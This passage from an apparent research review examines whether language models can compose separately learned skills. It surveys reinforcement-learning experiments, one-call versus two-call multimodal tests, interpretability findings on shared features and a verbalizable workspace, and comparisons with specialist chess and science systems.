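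Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *OMEGA* benchmark from 40 problem templates to test, among other things, whether models can combine skills they learned separately. For each pair of skills, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on problems that needed one skill or the other but never both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%. On problems about rotating figures inside polygons, it rose nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On problems that needed both skills, accuracy usually rose by a few points or not at all, and it did not rise on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots.

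Part of the failure may have a simpler explanation, because the model scored only 22% on one of the separate skills, matching patterns of letters, after training. A model that weak at one of the two skills a task requires will seldom complete the task. But this does not explain the cases in which the model had mastered both skills.

Sun and colleagues also took the two pairs with the largest gains on the combined problems, 7.5 and 15 points, and replaced one or both training skills with similar ones. Replacing one skill shrank the gain considerably, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. Reinforcement learning on almost any material can raise a model's scores, but these results suggest that the small gains came from the particular skills rather than from general practice at reasoning.

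### Combinations that models did learn

Three months later, several of the same researchers reported a much better result in programming. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon and give its position at a stated time. The training covered six kinds of problem, including rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity and several balls at once, with 1,000 examples of each and no combinations. The model then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds, such as a box that both moves and rotates, up from almost none before training.

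On the single-skill problems the trained model passed 70–85%. The product rule therefore predicts 49–72% for two skills together, so the model lost little or nothing by combining them. The program also had to merge the two skills in one calculation rather than run one after the other, because each point on the wall of a box that moves and rotates has a velocity that is the sum of the two motions. The model still scored near zero on problems with qualitatively new motion, such as a ball started so that its path repeats exactly.

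Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model could chain functions it had learned separately. The model first learned a set of string functions by next-token training, in which it imitates worked examples. Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions then made the model excellent at them, but it still could not chain them. Reinforcement learning on simple compositions did teach it to chain, and it then solved compositions it had not seen, including some with more functions than any in its training. The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

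*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also chains pairs of existing mathematics problems, by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum X of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which are 5 and 2, so X = 7. The second is to simplify an expression containing Y, where Y is 6 less than X. With Y = 1, the answer is 16p − 31. A solver who overlooks n = 2 gets X = 5 and Y = −1, and ends with 16p − 35. Checking only the final answer therefore also checks the intermediate one. Among the answers that Xu and colleagues analysed, only 0.43% had a correct ending after a wrong intermediate value.

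They trained models of four sizes on chains of two problems and tested them on chains of three. The last column shows the success rate per problem that would produce each score if the three problems were equally hard and the model's errors were independent.

| Model size (weights) | Trained on single problems | Trained on two-problem chains | Implied success per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% | 74% → 89% |
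| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% | 77% → 90% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% | 89% → 93% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% | 84% → 92% |

A moderate improvement in reliability at each step is enough to explain the large improvement on chains, so the scores alone don't prove that the models learned something specific to composition. The controls are better evidence that they did. With the 4-billion-weight model and 12,000 training prompts, training on chained problems gave an average of 30.3% on six standard tests, compared with 28.1% for the original problems. Putting the same two problems in one prompt without linking them gave 24.8%, and linking them but telling the model the intermediate value gave 28.0%. The benefit seems to depend on having to work out a result and then use it.

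Chaining problems across subjects also helped. A model trained on problems that began in physics and ended in mathematics averaged 32.6% on the same tests, compared with 29.5% for one trained on mathematics and then physics, and 26.8% for one trained on a mixture of the two. The chained set was far larger than the original mathematics set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chaining. In a smaller trial with 10,000 prompts from several sciences, the model trained on chained problems scored 25.7% and the one trained on a mixture scored 23.0%.

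These studies tend to test longer chains and new combinations together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested the two separately using the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They treated each arithmetic operation as a skill and the shape of the expression as the way the skills fit together. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers.

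To test new combinations at a familiar length, researchers removed the form A ÷ B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number form built on it. The original 1.5-billion-weight model could write such expressions but almost never did so for a puzzle that needed them, even over a very large number of attempts. After training on the remaining forms, it used the removed ones correctly. It mastered the three-number form before the longer forms that contain it, as expected if it was reusing the smaller form.

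Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the models found at least one right answer for 94–98% of four-number puzzles, 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles. On the six-number puzzles, the largest model did no better than the one with 3 billion weights.

The shape of a solution affected accuracy as much as its length did. To make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3, a player can write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), where the bracket equals one third. A model that writes from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out the bracket. The smallest model's answers were right 61% of the time when they divided one number by an expression containing the other three, and 88% of the time when they divided one pair by the other. For the largest model, the figures were 80% and 91%. Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck". It did not appear when the model learned by imitating solutions,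 so they attribute it to reinforcement learning and not to the puzzles.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Combinations in the training problems | Combination tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OMEGA* | None | Two mathematical skills in a new method | Little or no gain |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | None | Two physical effects in one simulation | 60–70%, from near zero |
| Yuan and colleagues | Simple chains of functions | New and longer chains | Learned |
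| Xu and colleagues | Chains of two problems | Chains of three | 69–80%, against 40–70% |
| Park and colleagues | Other arithmetic forms | Forms left out of training | Learned |

The structure of the task accounts for much of the contrast between the two studies that trained on no combinations. *RL Grokking Recipe* explains that programming skills combine structurally, as modules that fit into one simulation, while the mathematics problems call for a new strategy. This is plausible, since the polynomial problem needs an idea that neither skill supplies. However, the two studies also used different models, and Qwen3 had probably seen many combinations during pretraining, in code where programmers merge one module with another, even though its reinforcement learning included none.

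Including combinations in training matters most for chains. The string experiments isolate this factor, because the same starting model failed after practice on single functions but succeeded after practice on simple chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry, in which training on composed tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for composed tasks. Practice on separate skills can still help, however. Xu and colleagues found that a small mathematics model's accuracy rose by 2.3 points on single problems and 6.6 points on linked pairs after ordinary reinforcement learning.

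Sparse rewards can also make it hard for a model to learn to combine skills it already has. GRPO provides no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model solves a composed problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only about 0.8% of the time.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small calculations, passing each result to the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved a model that had imitated some two-part examples, but did not improve one that knew only the separate calculations. *Select and Improve* notes a tension with the string experiments, where reinforcement learning taught composition to a model that knew only the separate functions. A likely reason is that the string training included chains simple enough for the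 model to solve occasionally. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on four-step string problems kept scoring below 3%. When the model first imitated composed examples, it scored about 40%, and reinforcement learning with half as much training text then raised the score to about 50%.

A more generous reward can also get training started. On one family of programming puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each problem, and it learned nothing when rewarded only for perfect programs. *RL Grokking Recipe* first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched back to the strict reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. The partial-credit stage failed on a harder family of puzzles.

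Researchers still disagree about what reinforcement learning contributes. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied models with up to 32 billion weights that wrote short programs. A handful of examples that no shortcut could solve was enough to teach composition, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the opposite for a small network that rewrites strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, the network solved problems that it had rarely solved beforehand, even when it had been allowed many more attempts. However, it had been pretrained on chains of rewrites, so it had already practised taking one step after another. In both studies,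 the models had seen some form of composition before reinforcement learning began.

### Combining skills from the prompt or from memory

A user cannot retrain a model for each request, so the chess lesson in Hindi depends on in-context composition. Liu and colleagues found that showing a model examples of the separate skills can make it worse at combining them. They attribute the difficulty to the model having to recognise that the query needs a combination and match each skill to the right step.

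Their theoretical analysis examines whether a learner could do this in principle. With H basic skills and T steps there are Hᵀ possible chains, so ten skills and three steps give 1,000. Learning each chain from scratch would be impractical, but a learner that already knows the ten skills only has to identify which chain the prompt requires. That takes about ten bits of information, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10, and a few worked examples of the whole task can supply them. Even when the prompt contains enough information, the model may fail to use it.

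Questions that require two remembered facts raise the same difficulty. To say when a novel's author was born, a model has to recall who wrote the novel and then recall that person's date of birth. If it writes down the author's name first, it then has only one fact left to recall. If it has to answer without writing the name, its activations must represent the name early enough for later layers to look up the date.

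In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned language models on invented facts so that no answer could come from pretraining. The models could combine two facts when they wrote out their reasoning. When they answered without writing out their reasoning, they did no better than chance if they had learned the facts from separate documents, but they could answer if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. Training stored even the separately learned facts in the same weights, so storing facts in one network does not by itself let a model combine them without written reasoning.

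### One call or two

*Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025) is the closest test of whether being one model helps. It tested seven open models on tasks that need one visual skill and one textual skill, and compared two ways of using the same weights. In direct inference, the model receives the picture and the question and answers in a single call. In cascaded inference, one call turns the picture into text and a second call solves the problem from that text. The experimenters join the two calls by hand. The skill composition gap is the cascaded score minus the direct score. Both set-ups prompt the model to reason step by step, so the comparison is not simply between answers with and without written reasoning.

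Each task divides easily into separate skills. In the first, the model has to read standard questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge that have been turned into images of text, and then answer them. In the second, it has to find every object of one kind in a photograph and count them. In the third, it sees four playing cards and either says where a fifth belongs in the sequence or adds up their values under rules about suit and colour.

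The average scores, for one call and then for two, were:

| Model | Questions in images | Counting objects | Playing cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 Vicuna, 13 billion weights | 18.9% → 41.1% | not tested for the gap | 12.0% → 12.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6 Mistral, 7 billion | 29.1% → 45.7% | not tested for the gap | 17.6% → 21.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 55.4% → 74.5% | not tested for the gap | 28.0% → 50.9% |
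| Molmo, 7 billion | 53.1% → 61.8% | 58.6% → 24.6% | 38.8% → 46.8% |
| Molmo, 72 billion | 75.4% → 80.9% | 61.0% → 59.5% | 79.4% → 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 77.7% → 80.1% | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 89.5% → 89.8% | 67.2% → 70.6% | 97.7% → 98.4% |

Two calls worked better in every case except Molmo on counting. The counting comparison leaves out the LLaVA and Llama models because their developers had not trained them to detect objects.

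Ontalvilla and colleagues also gave each model the original text of the questions, which removes any reading errors. Llama averaged 77.0% with this text and 74.5% with two calls, so reading errors lowered its score by only 2.5 points. Going from two calls to one lowered its score by another 19 points, although it used the same weights throughout.

The Molmo results support the same reading. Ontalvilla and colleagues tested the two counting skills separately on one set of photographs. The smaller Molmo model detected the objects correctly 47% of the time and counted words in a list correctly 38% of the time. The product is 18%, close to the 16% it scored with two calls. In a single call it scored 57%. It could hardly have reached 57% by combining two such weak skills, so it had probably learned to count objects in pictures as a separate skill. Ontalvilla and colleagues think its developers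 may have trained it on that task directly.

Direct practice also seems to explain some of the small gaps. Molmo's training data included mathematics problems shown in images, and Qwen's included forms, invoices and tables. The gap for the smaller Qwen model grew from 2.5 points on questions shown in images to 8.9 points on the card games, which it was less likely to have practised.

Ontalvilla and colleagues then tried to close the gap within a single call. They wrote prompts that told the model which skills to use and in what order, such as reading the text and then solving the problem. This raised the average score of six of the seven models, but all seven still averaged lower than they did with two calls. Llama's average rose only from 47.6% to 48.6%, compared with 67.7% with two calls. One possible reason is that the second call's prompt contains no picture, so the model works under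 the conditions in which it learned to reason about text.

They also fine-tuned Llama by having it solve each problem in text form, then training it to produce the same solution from the picture. Its single-call score at adding up cards rose from 11.3% to 71.9%, compared with 44.2% for two calls before the training. Training on adding cards also raised its score at placing them from 44.6% to 60.6%. However, no fine-tuned version matched the two-call score on questions in images, and training on counting objects lowered the model's score at adding cards to 1.3%. A model can thus learn to combine particular skills in one call, but the ability transfers unevenly to other tasks.

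The two-call system had an advantage because it could use more computing and people had divided the task for it. The tasks also suited a text interface, since a list of four cards contains everything the second call needs. If the task were to describe the mood of a painting, much more would be lost in putting the painting into text. Both calls went to the same general model, so the experiment does not show that narrow systems would do as well.

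These seven models are also not straightforwardly single, because their developers built each one by attaching an image network to a pretrained language model and training the pair further. The two parts exchange activations, which can carry far more information than a sentence of text. Yet in most of these tests, the models did worse when they relied on the activations than when they first wrote themselves a short text, presumably because training had not taught the language part to make full use of the activations.

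### What the experiments say about the tests

On the combined-task test, the seven models mostly do worse in a single call than a two-step system that passes only text between the steps. The exception is the smaller Molmo model's counting, and it remains an exception even when a weak component is replaced. An engineer could handle the second step, counting the words in a list, with a few lines of ordinary code that make no errors. The two-step system would then be right about as often as the model detects the objects correctly, which is 47% of the time for the smaller Molmo and 66% for the larger. In a single call on the same photographs, the two models score 57% and 58%, so the smaller one would still do better than the two-step system and the larger one would do worse.

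None of the reinforcement learning studies compared its model with an assembled system, but we can work out how such a system would do on some of their tasks. Two short programs can compute g(f(x)) perfectly by passing a string from one to the other, and this works for any number of functions. A model that learns to do the same has gained a useful ability, but separate systems can have it too. In contrast, a program that finds whole-number divisors and a program that finds real roots cannot solve the polynomial problem by exchanging their answers. A single model could have shown a real advantage on that problem, but the model in *OMEGA* did not show one.

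The bouncing-ball programs are the most favourable case for the single model. One specialist could predict the ball's position in a rotating box and another could predict it in a moving box, but no rule could use those two positions to work out where the ball would be in a box that both rotates and moves. A third model could merge the specialists' code instead, but it would need much the same skill as the single model. Nobody has compared the single model with a combination of specialists on this task.

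Almost no one has run the growth test. Ontalvilla and colleagues used only two skills per task, and the studies with longer chains did not compare the single model with an assembled system. The single model's accuracy falls as chains lengthen, but so would that of an assembled system whose parts make errors. Xu and colleagues' linked problems would suit the test well. For chains of two to ten problems, an experimenter could send each problem to a separate model call, pass on only the number it produces, and compare the results with those from one long answer. Passing on only the number loses nothing relevant, so any advantage for the long answer would have to come from the model's own working, for instance from noticing an earlier mistake.

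The string experiments are also relevant to the new-skill test. After learning to chain functions in one task, the model could chain skills in another without more practice at chaining. If a developer adds a new skill to such a model, the model may need little extra training to combine that skill with its old ones. In a system assembled from specialists, only the coordinator would need the ability to chain skills.

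### From small open models to frontier ones

Nearly all the trained models in these studies had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and most practised on a few thousand problems of a few types. Successes at this scale are better evidence about larger models than failures are. If a model with 4 billion weights can combine two simulation skills that it practised separately, a larger one with more training presumably can too. A failure may only mean that the model was too small, or that its training produced too few correct answers to learn from.

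The effect of model size varied by task. With the larger Qwen model, the gap between one call and two almost vanished on questions in images and on cards, though on cards that model had little room for improvement. On counting, the gap fell only from 4.6 to 3.5 points. In Countdown, a model with 7 billion weights did no better on the longest puzzles than one with 3 billion. *OMEGA* did include four leading models from early 2025, and their accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as problems became more complex. However, those models are now several generations old, and the problems made a single skill harder instead of combining two.

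Repeating the controlled experiments on frontier models would be difficult because outsiders seldom know what those models were trained on, which is why Ontalvilla and colleagues left out closed models. Whether a model has combined two skills for the first time or has seen many similar combinations in training determines how it will do on combinations that nobody has thought to train, though a user may not care about the difference. On such combinations, the small models did well when the parts fitted together in a familiar way and badly when the task needed a new idea.

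## What is found inside general models

Test scores cannot show whether a model that does two tasks uses one method for both or a separate method for each. To find out, researchers search the network's activations for features, patterns that stand for something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then alter a feature while the network is running and see which answers change.

### How researchers find a feature and test it

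Each layer of a language model reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. The units inside a layer are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated jobs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The stand-in replaced many of the model's units with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they graphed how the active features influenced each other and the answer.

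One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked Dallas to Texas, then Texas and "capital" to Austin. Because the graph described the stand-in model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so the model was both reasoning in two steps and using a memorised link.

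The Dallas result shows that a model can take two steps internally, but not that it can do so with any two facts it has learned. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, models could not combine two separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. The results may differ because those facts were invented and new to the models, while many documents mention Dallas, Texas and Austin, often together.

A successful swap shows that the model uses a feature for that answer. Researchers can show that two tasks share the feature only if altering it changes the answers to both. Failing to find a shared feature proves little, because the tools miss much of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as existence proofs. A strong intervention can also break the network, so the most convincing result is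 a specific new answer that the researchers predicted, such as "Sacramento".

### Features that several tasks use

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the same features for smallness and for opposites led to a feature for largeness, while other features represented which language to answer in. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

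Languages are a favourable case, because they describe the same world and the training data includes translations. Addition is a harder test. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. The second path used features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The same features were active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume, which depends on the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced these features with those for 9 plus 9, the last digit of the predicted year changed accordingly.

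Although nothing in the journal reference looks like a sum, one network identified that arithmetic was needed, supplied the numbers and did the calculation. A calculator could do only the last step. However, when asked how it adds, the model describes the method taught at school, which is not the method it uses.

### A common workspace

These examples show that particular features are shared, but not how one part of a model passes a result to whichever other part uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studied this in later Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that specialised brain processes post information to a workspace that many other processes can read.

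They began by looking for activations that make a model likely to say a particular word, now or later in its answer. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects that occur only in one context. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can make up together. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

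The method finds words that the model is ready to output, and altering them changes the output, as expected. Altering them also changes reasoning that the model never writes out. For example, when the prompt mentioned an animal that spins webs and asked how many legs it has, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

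| Swap | Effect on the answers | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The unspoken middle step in two-step questions, such as spider for ant | The answer fits the new middle step | 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| One country, month, animal or number for another, across 16 kinds of question | The capital, language or continent is that of the new country, for example | 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
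| Spanish for French, after a passage in Spanish | The model names Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language, but still continues the passage in Spanish | Nearly every trial, on eight passages |

The second row gives the most direct evidence about sharing, because the researchers made the same swap for every question. If the model kept a separate representation of France for each kind of question, one swap should not have changed the answers about capitals, languages and continents together. Swapping worked well for countries and badly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that its representations of them may not line up with the words for them.

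The researchers also tested whether the J-space itself was responsible. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of the middle step without using their word directions, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, did so in 28% of trials. That fell to 6% when they also stopped the new concept from entering the J-space at later layers.

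Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each word left the model able to classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but at the heaviest setting its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its translations, analogies and summaries also became much worse. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working. This helps explain why written intermediate steps improved composition in earlier experiments, since a model that writes down a result no longer has to hold it internally.

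### What a workspace would do for composition

When processes in a network share a common format, each one only has to write to that format or read from it, much as separate systems do when they share an interface. In the chess lesson, the processes that analyse the position could pass the idea of a fork to those that write Hindi, even if training had never connected the two directly. Nobody has tested this example, but the swaps show the same kind of access for ideas of countries and animals.

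The weights also seem suited to this format. The next layer amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between words, copied these directions especially well. When the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations, the model reported it 54% of the time. Disabling these heads cut that rate to 9%.

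The J-space has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer. The model also had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. A task that needs ten skills might therefore exceed what the model can combine without writing anything down, although it can look back at earlier words and write down intermediate results.

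The word-like format of the J-space also helps the case for assembled systems. If the information that matters for flexible reasoning can be put into words, a text interface could carry much of it between separate systems. But the method could only find concepts that have a one-token name, so it may have missed ideas that are hard to put into words. It also treats the contents as an unordered set, so a reader cannot tell from a list containing "king", "knight" and "attack" which piece attacks which.

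### How far the result holds up

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, tried with colleagues to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. He regards the main claims as replicated, although only some of the experiments worked. The multilingual swaps succeeded, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team had made a mistake.

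The results on two-step questions were ambiguous in Qwen, because swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. France and Paris may have similar representations, in which case replacing "France" also replaces part of "Paris" and no second step is needed. Gurnee and colleagues had tested this explanation on Claude, where swaps of the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model computed the country first and then the capital.

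In a commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness question whether the J-space is one mechanism. They accept that some representations are unusually accessible, but say these might reach the rest of the model by several independent routes, with one set useful for arithmetic and another for creative writing. Directions chosen for their influence on what the model says are likely to be influential in other ways too. The special attention heads are some evidence of a common route, but the researchers consider it inconclusive because the scores are averages and the heads may carry only fragments of the J-space.

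The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. In the neuroscientific theory, a workspace connects separate modules, and Gurnee and colleagues found no clear evidence of such modules in Claude. But when comparing one model with many systems, it matters more whether different tasks can use the same stored result, and the swaps show that some tasks can.

### Specialists inside one network

Mixture-of-experts models are built with separate parts that could specialize, but only part of each layer is divided into experts. Every token still passes through the same attention heads, and all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream. The router also chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, so no expert handles a whole task.

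In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined a model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process any given token. The router used much the same mixture of experts for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific articles, although the researchers had expected experts to specialise by topic. Its choices matched the form of the text more closely than the topic. For instance, it tended to send the indentation in computer code to the same experts.

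Other designs produce more specialisation. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 64 smaller experts in each layer, some of which were used much more for certain subjects than for others. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that adds a shared expert, which processes every token. When the developers switched this expert off and activated one more specialist instead, the model's loss rose sharply. The shared expert evidently performed computations that the specialists relied on and could not replace.

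Goldfeder and colleagues' description of such models as specialised on the inside therefore fits some designs better than others. Recording which experts are active shows only a correlation between experts and skills, so it cannot replace disabling one skill's experts and checking whether the other skills suffer.

### Duplicated and tangled representations

A network without separate experts may still keep its skills apart, or mix them in ways that do not help. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, in which the network stores what should be one idea in several redundant pieces (fractured) and behaviours that should be independent affect each other (entangled).

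Researchers compared two sets of small networks, in which each network draws a single picture, such as a skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred the first set over many generations by choosing images they liked. The researchers trained the second set to reproduce the same pictures by the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error. The pictures were almost identical, but the networks responded differently to changes in their weights. In the bred skull network, changing one weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense.

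*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point mathematically: two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data but give different results once someone intervenes on them. A general model with a fractured idea of a fork might use it correctly in English and overlook it in Hindi, and correcting the English copy would not correct the Hindi one. High scores on familiar tasks would not reveal the problem.

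How much this applies to language models is uncertain. A network that draws only one skull gains little from a reusable representation of a mouth, while a model trained on millions of texts can reduce its error on many of them with one good representation. The country swaps, which were the most reliable, are evidence against complete fracturing. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, nearly half of the trials failed even at double strength, and some may have failed because the swap missed duplicate representations.

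Krakauer and colleagues see a different sign of separateness in Anthropic's remark that describing a model's mechanisms faithfully takes an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in simple contexts. To them, this suggests great capability without economical ideas. But a large graph can contain many reused parts, so its size doesn't show whether tasks share them. If 100 tasks each involved 10,000 features, a model might have a million features that each serve one task, or 10,000 that serve all of them, and the graph for each task would be equally large. A better measure would be how quickly the total number of features grows as researchers add tasks. Graph size also depends on the tool used to analyze the model, since a poorly chosen set of features can make a simple mechanism look complicated.

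### Separate networks that become alike

Shared representations would be less distinctive of a single model if separate networks learned the same ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argued that capable networks are converging on the same representations because they all model the same world. The study gave images to vision networks and their captions to language models, then compared which items each network treated as similar. The score for each item was the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours that both networks had in common, so two shared neighbours gave a score of 0.2. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest average was only about 0.16 out of 1. The paper left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

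Later tests have had mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one text network's representations into another's without any matching pairs of examples, which would hardly be possible if the two networks had nothing in common. But both networks represented text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that larger networks can score as more similar merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though networks still agreed to some extent on which items are neighbours.

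Networks that agree in this way represent similar relations between items, but their individual units need not correspond. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks would therefore still normally produce a network that doesn't work. A small trained translator might let one network use the other's activations, so that engineers could connect them without passing text between them. This is more promising for networks trained on broad data than for narrow ones. AlphaZero's chess network has only processed board positions, and nothing in its training rewards it for representing them the way a language model represents sentences about them.

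## One model, a specialist and an assembled system on the same task

A language model can, however, learn to use what a chess network computes. In October 2026, Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released Queen, a four-billion-weight system containing a board-reading network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes how a small off-the-shelf language model reads what that network computes about a position, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Moves with written reasons are most of what the learner who wanted a chess lesson in Hindi was missing.

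Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, show what each part contributes. A player rated R can expect

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

points per game against an opponent rated R′, with half a point for a draw. The Leela network alone rates 2987, Queen 2697 and the language model without the network 514. Queen would therefore take about 16% of the points in a match against the network inside it. The language model lost all 32 of its games, so its exact rating means little, but Queen's strength clearly comes from the network. The language model adds the explanation, at a cost of 290 points in playing strength. A rating does not measure explanations, and the reasons Queen gives may not be the ones behind the network's preference.

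### Games, proteins and weather

At chess, narrow programs remain far ahead of general models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list that rates the engine Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, with its full search, at 3444. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) records that the best of 265 models on a leaderboard for language models was rated 1869 in the same month.

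These lists may not use the same scale, and a language model's rating depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's o3 earned an estimated 1686 in a tournament in August 2025, according to Chessdom, but only 758 in *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), where it played an engine with its reasoning effort set to low. Even a shift of that size would close only about half the gap to Stockfish. None of 13 language models in *ChessArena* (2026) beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and that result doesn't depend on a rating scale.

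The type of network used in language models can play chess very well if its developers devote its training to the game. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a Llama language model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630. DeepMind's chess-only network, which has the same general design as a language model and 270 million weights, reached 2895 in fast online games. OpenAI's old gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general model, plays at about 1700 by predicting the next move without any reasoning in words. Nobody has shown whether a frontier model could take on as much chess training as the specialists without losing other skills.

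The available test for Go is based on the assumption that the narrow system is better. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 positions with an answer key from KataGo, a Go engine. A language model can at best match all of KataGo's answers, so the test could not show that a model was stronger than KataGo.

General models hardly compete with specialist systems at predicting protein structures or weather. AlphaFold 2 achieved a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind trial of methods for predicting protein structures. GenCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2024, beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. AlphaFold 2 was compared with other prediction methods and GenCast with a physics simulation, so these figures do not show how far either system is ahead of a general model. To compete directly,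 a language model would have to write out the coordinates of thousands of atoms, or the temperature at every point on a global grid. Running the specialist program and reading the result is far more practical.

### Programming and mathematics

General models have overtaken more specialised ones in programming contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI models: o1, o1-ioi and o3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. It made o1-ioi by giving o1 extra training on programming problems and adding a hand-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. The later model o3 had more reinforcement learning than either, but no hand-designed contest strategy.

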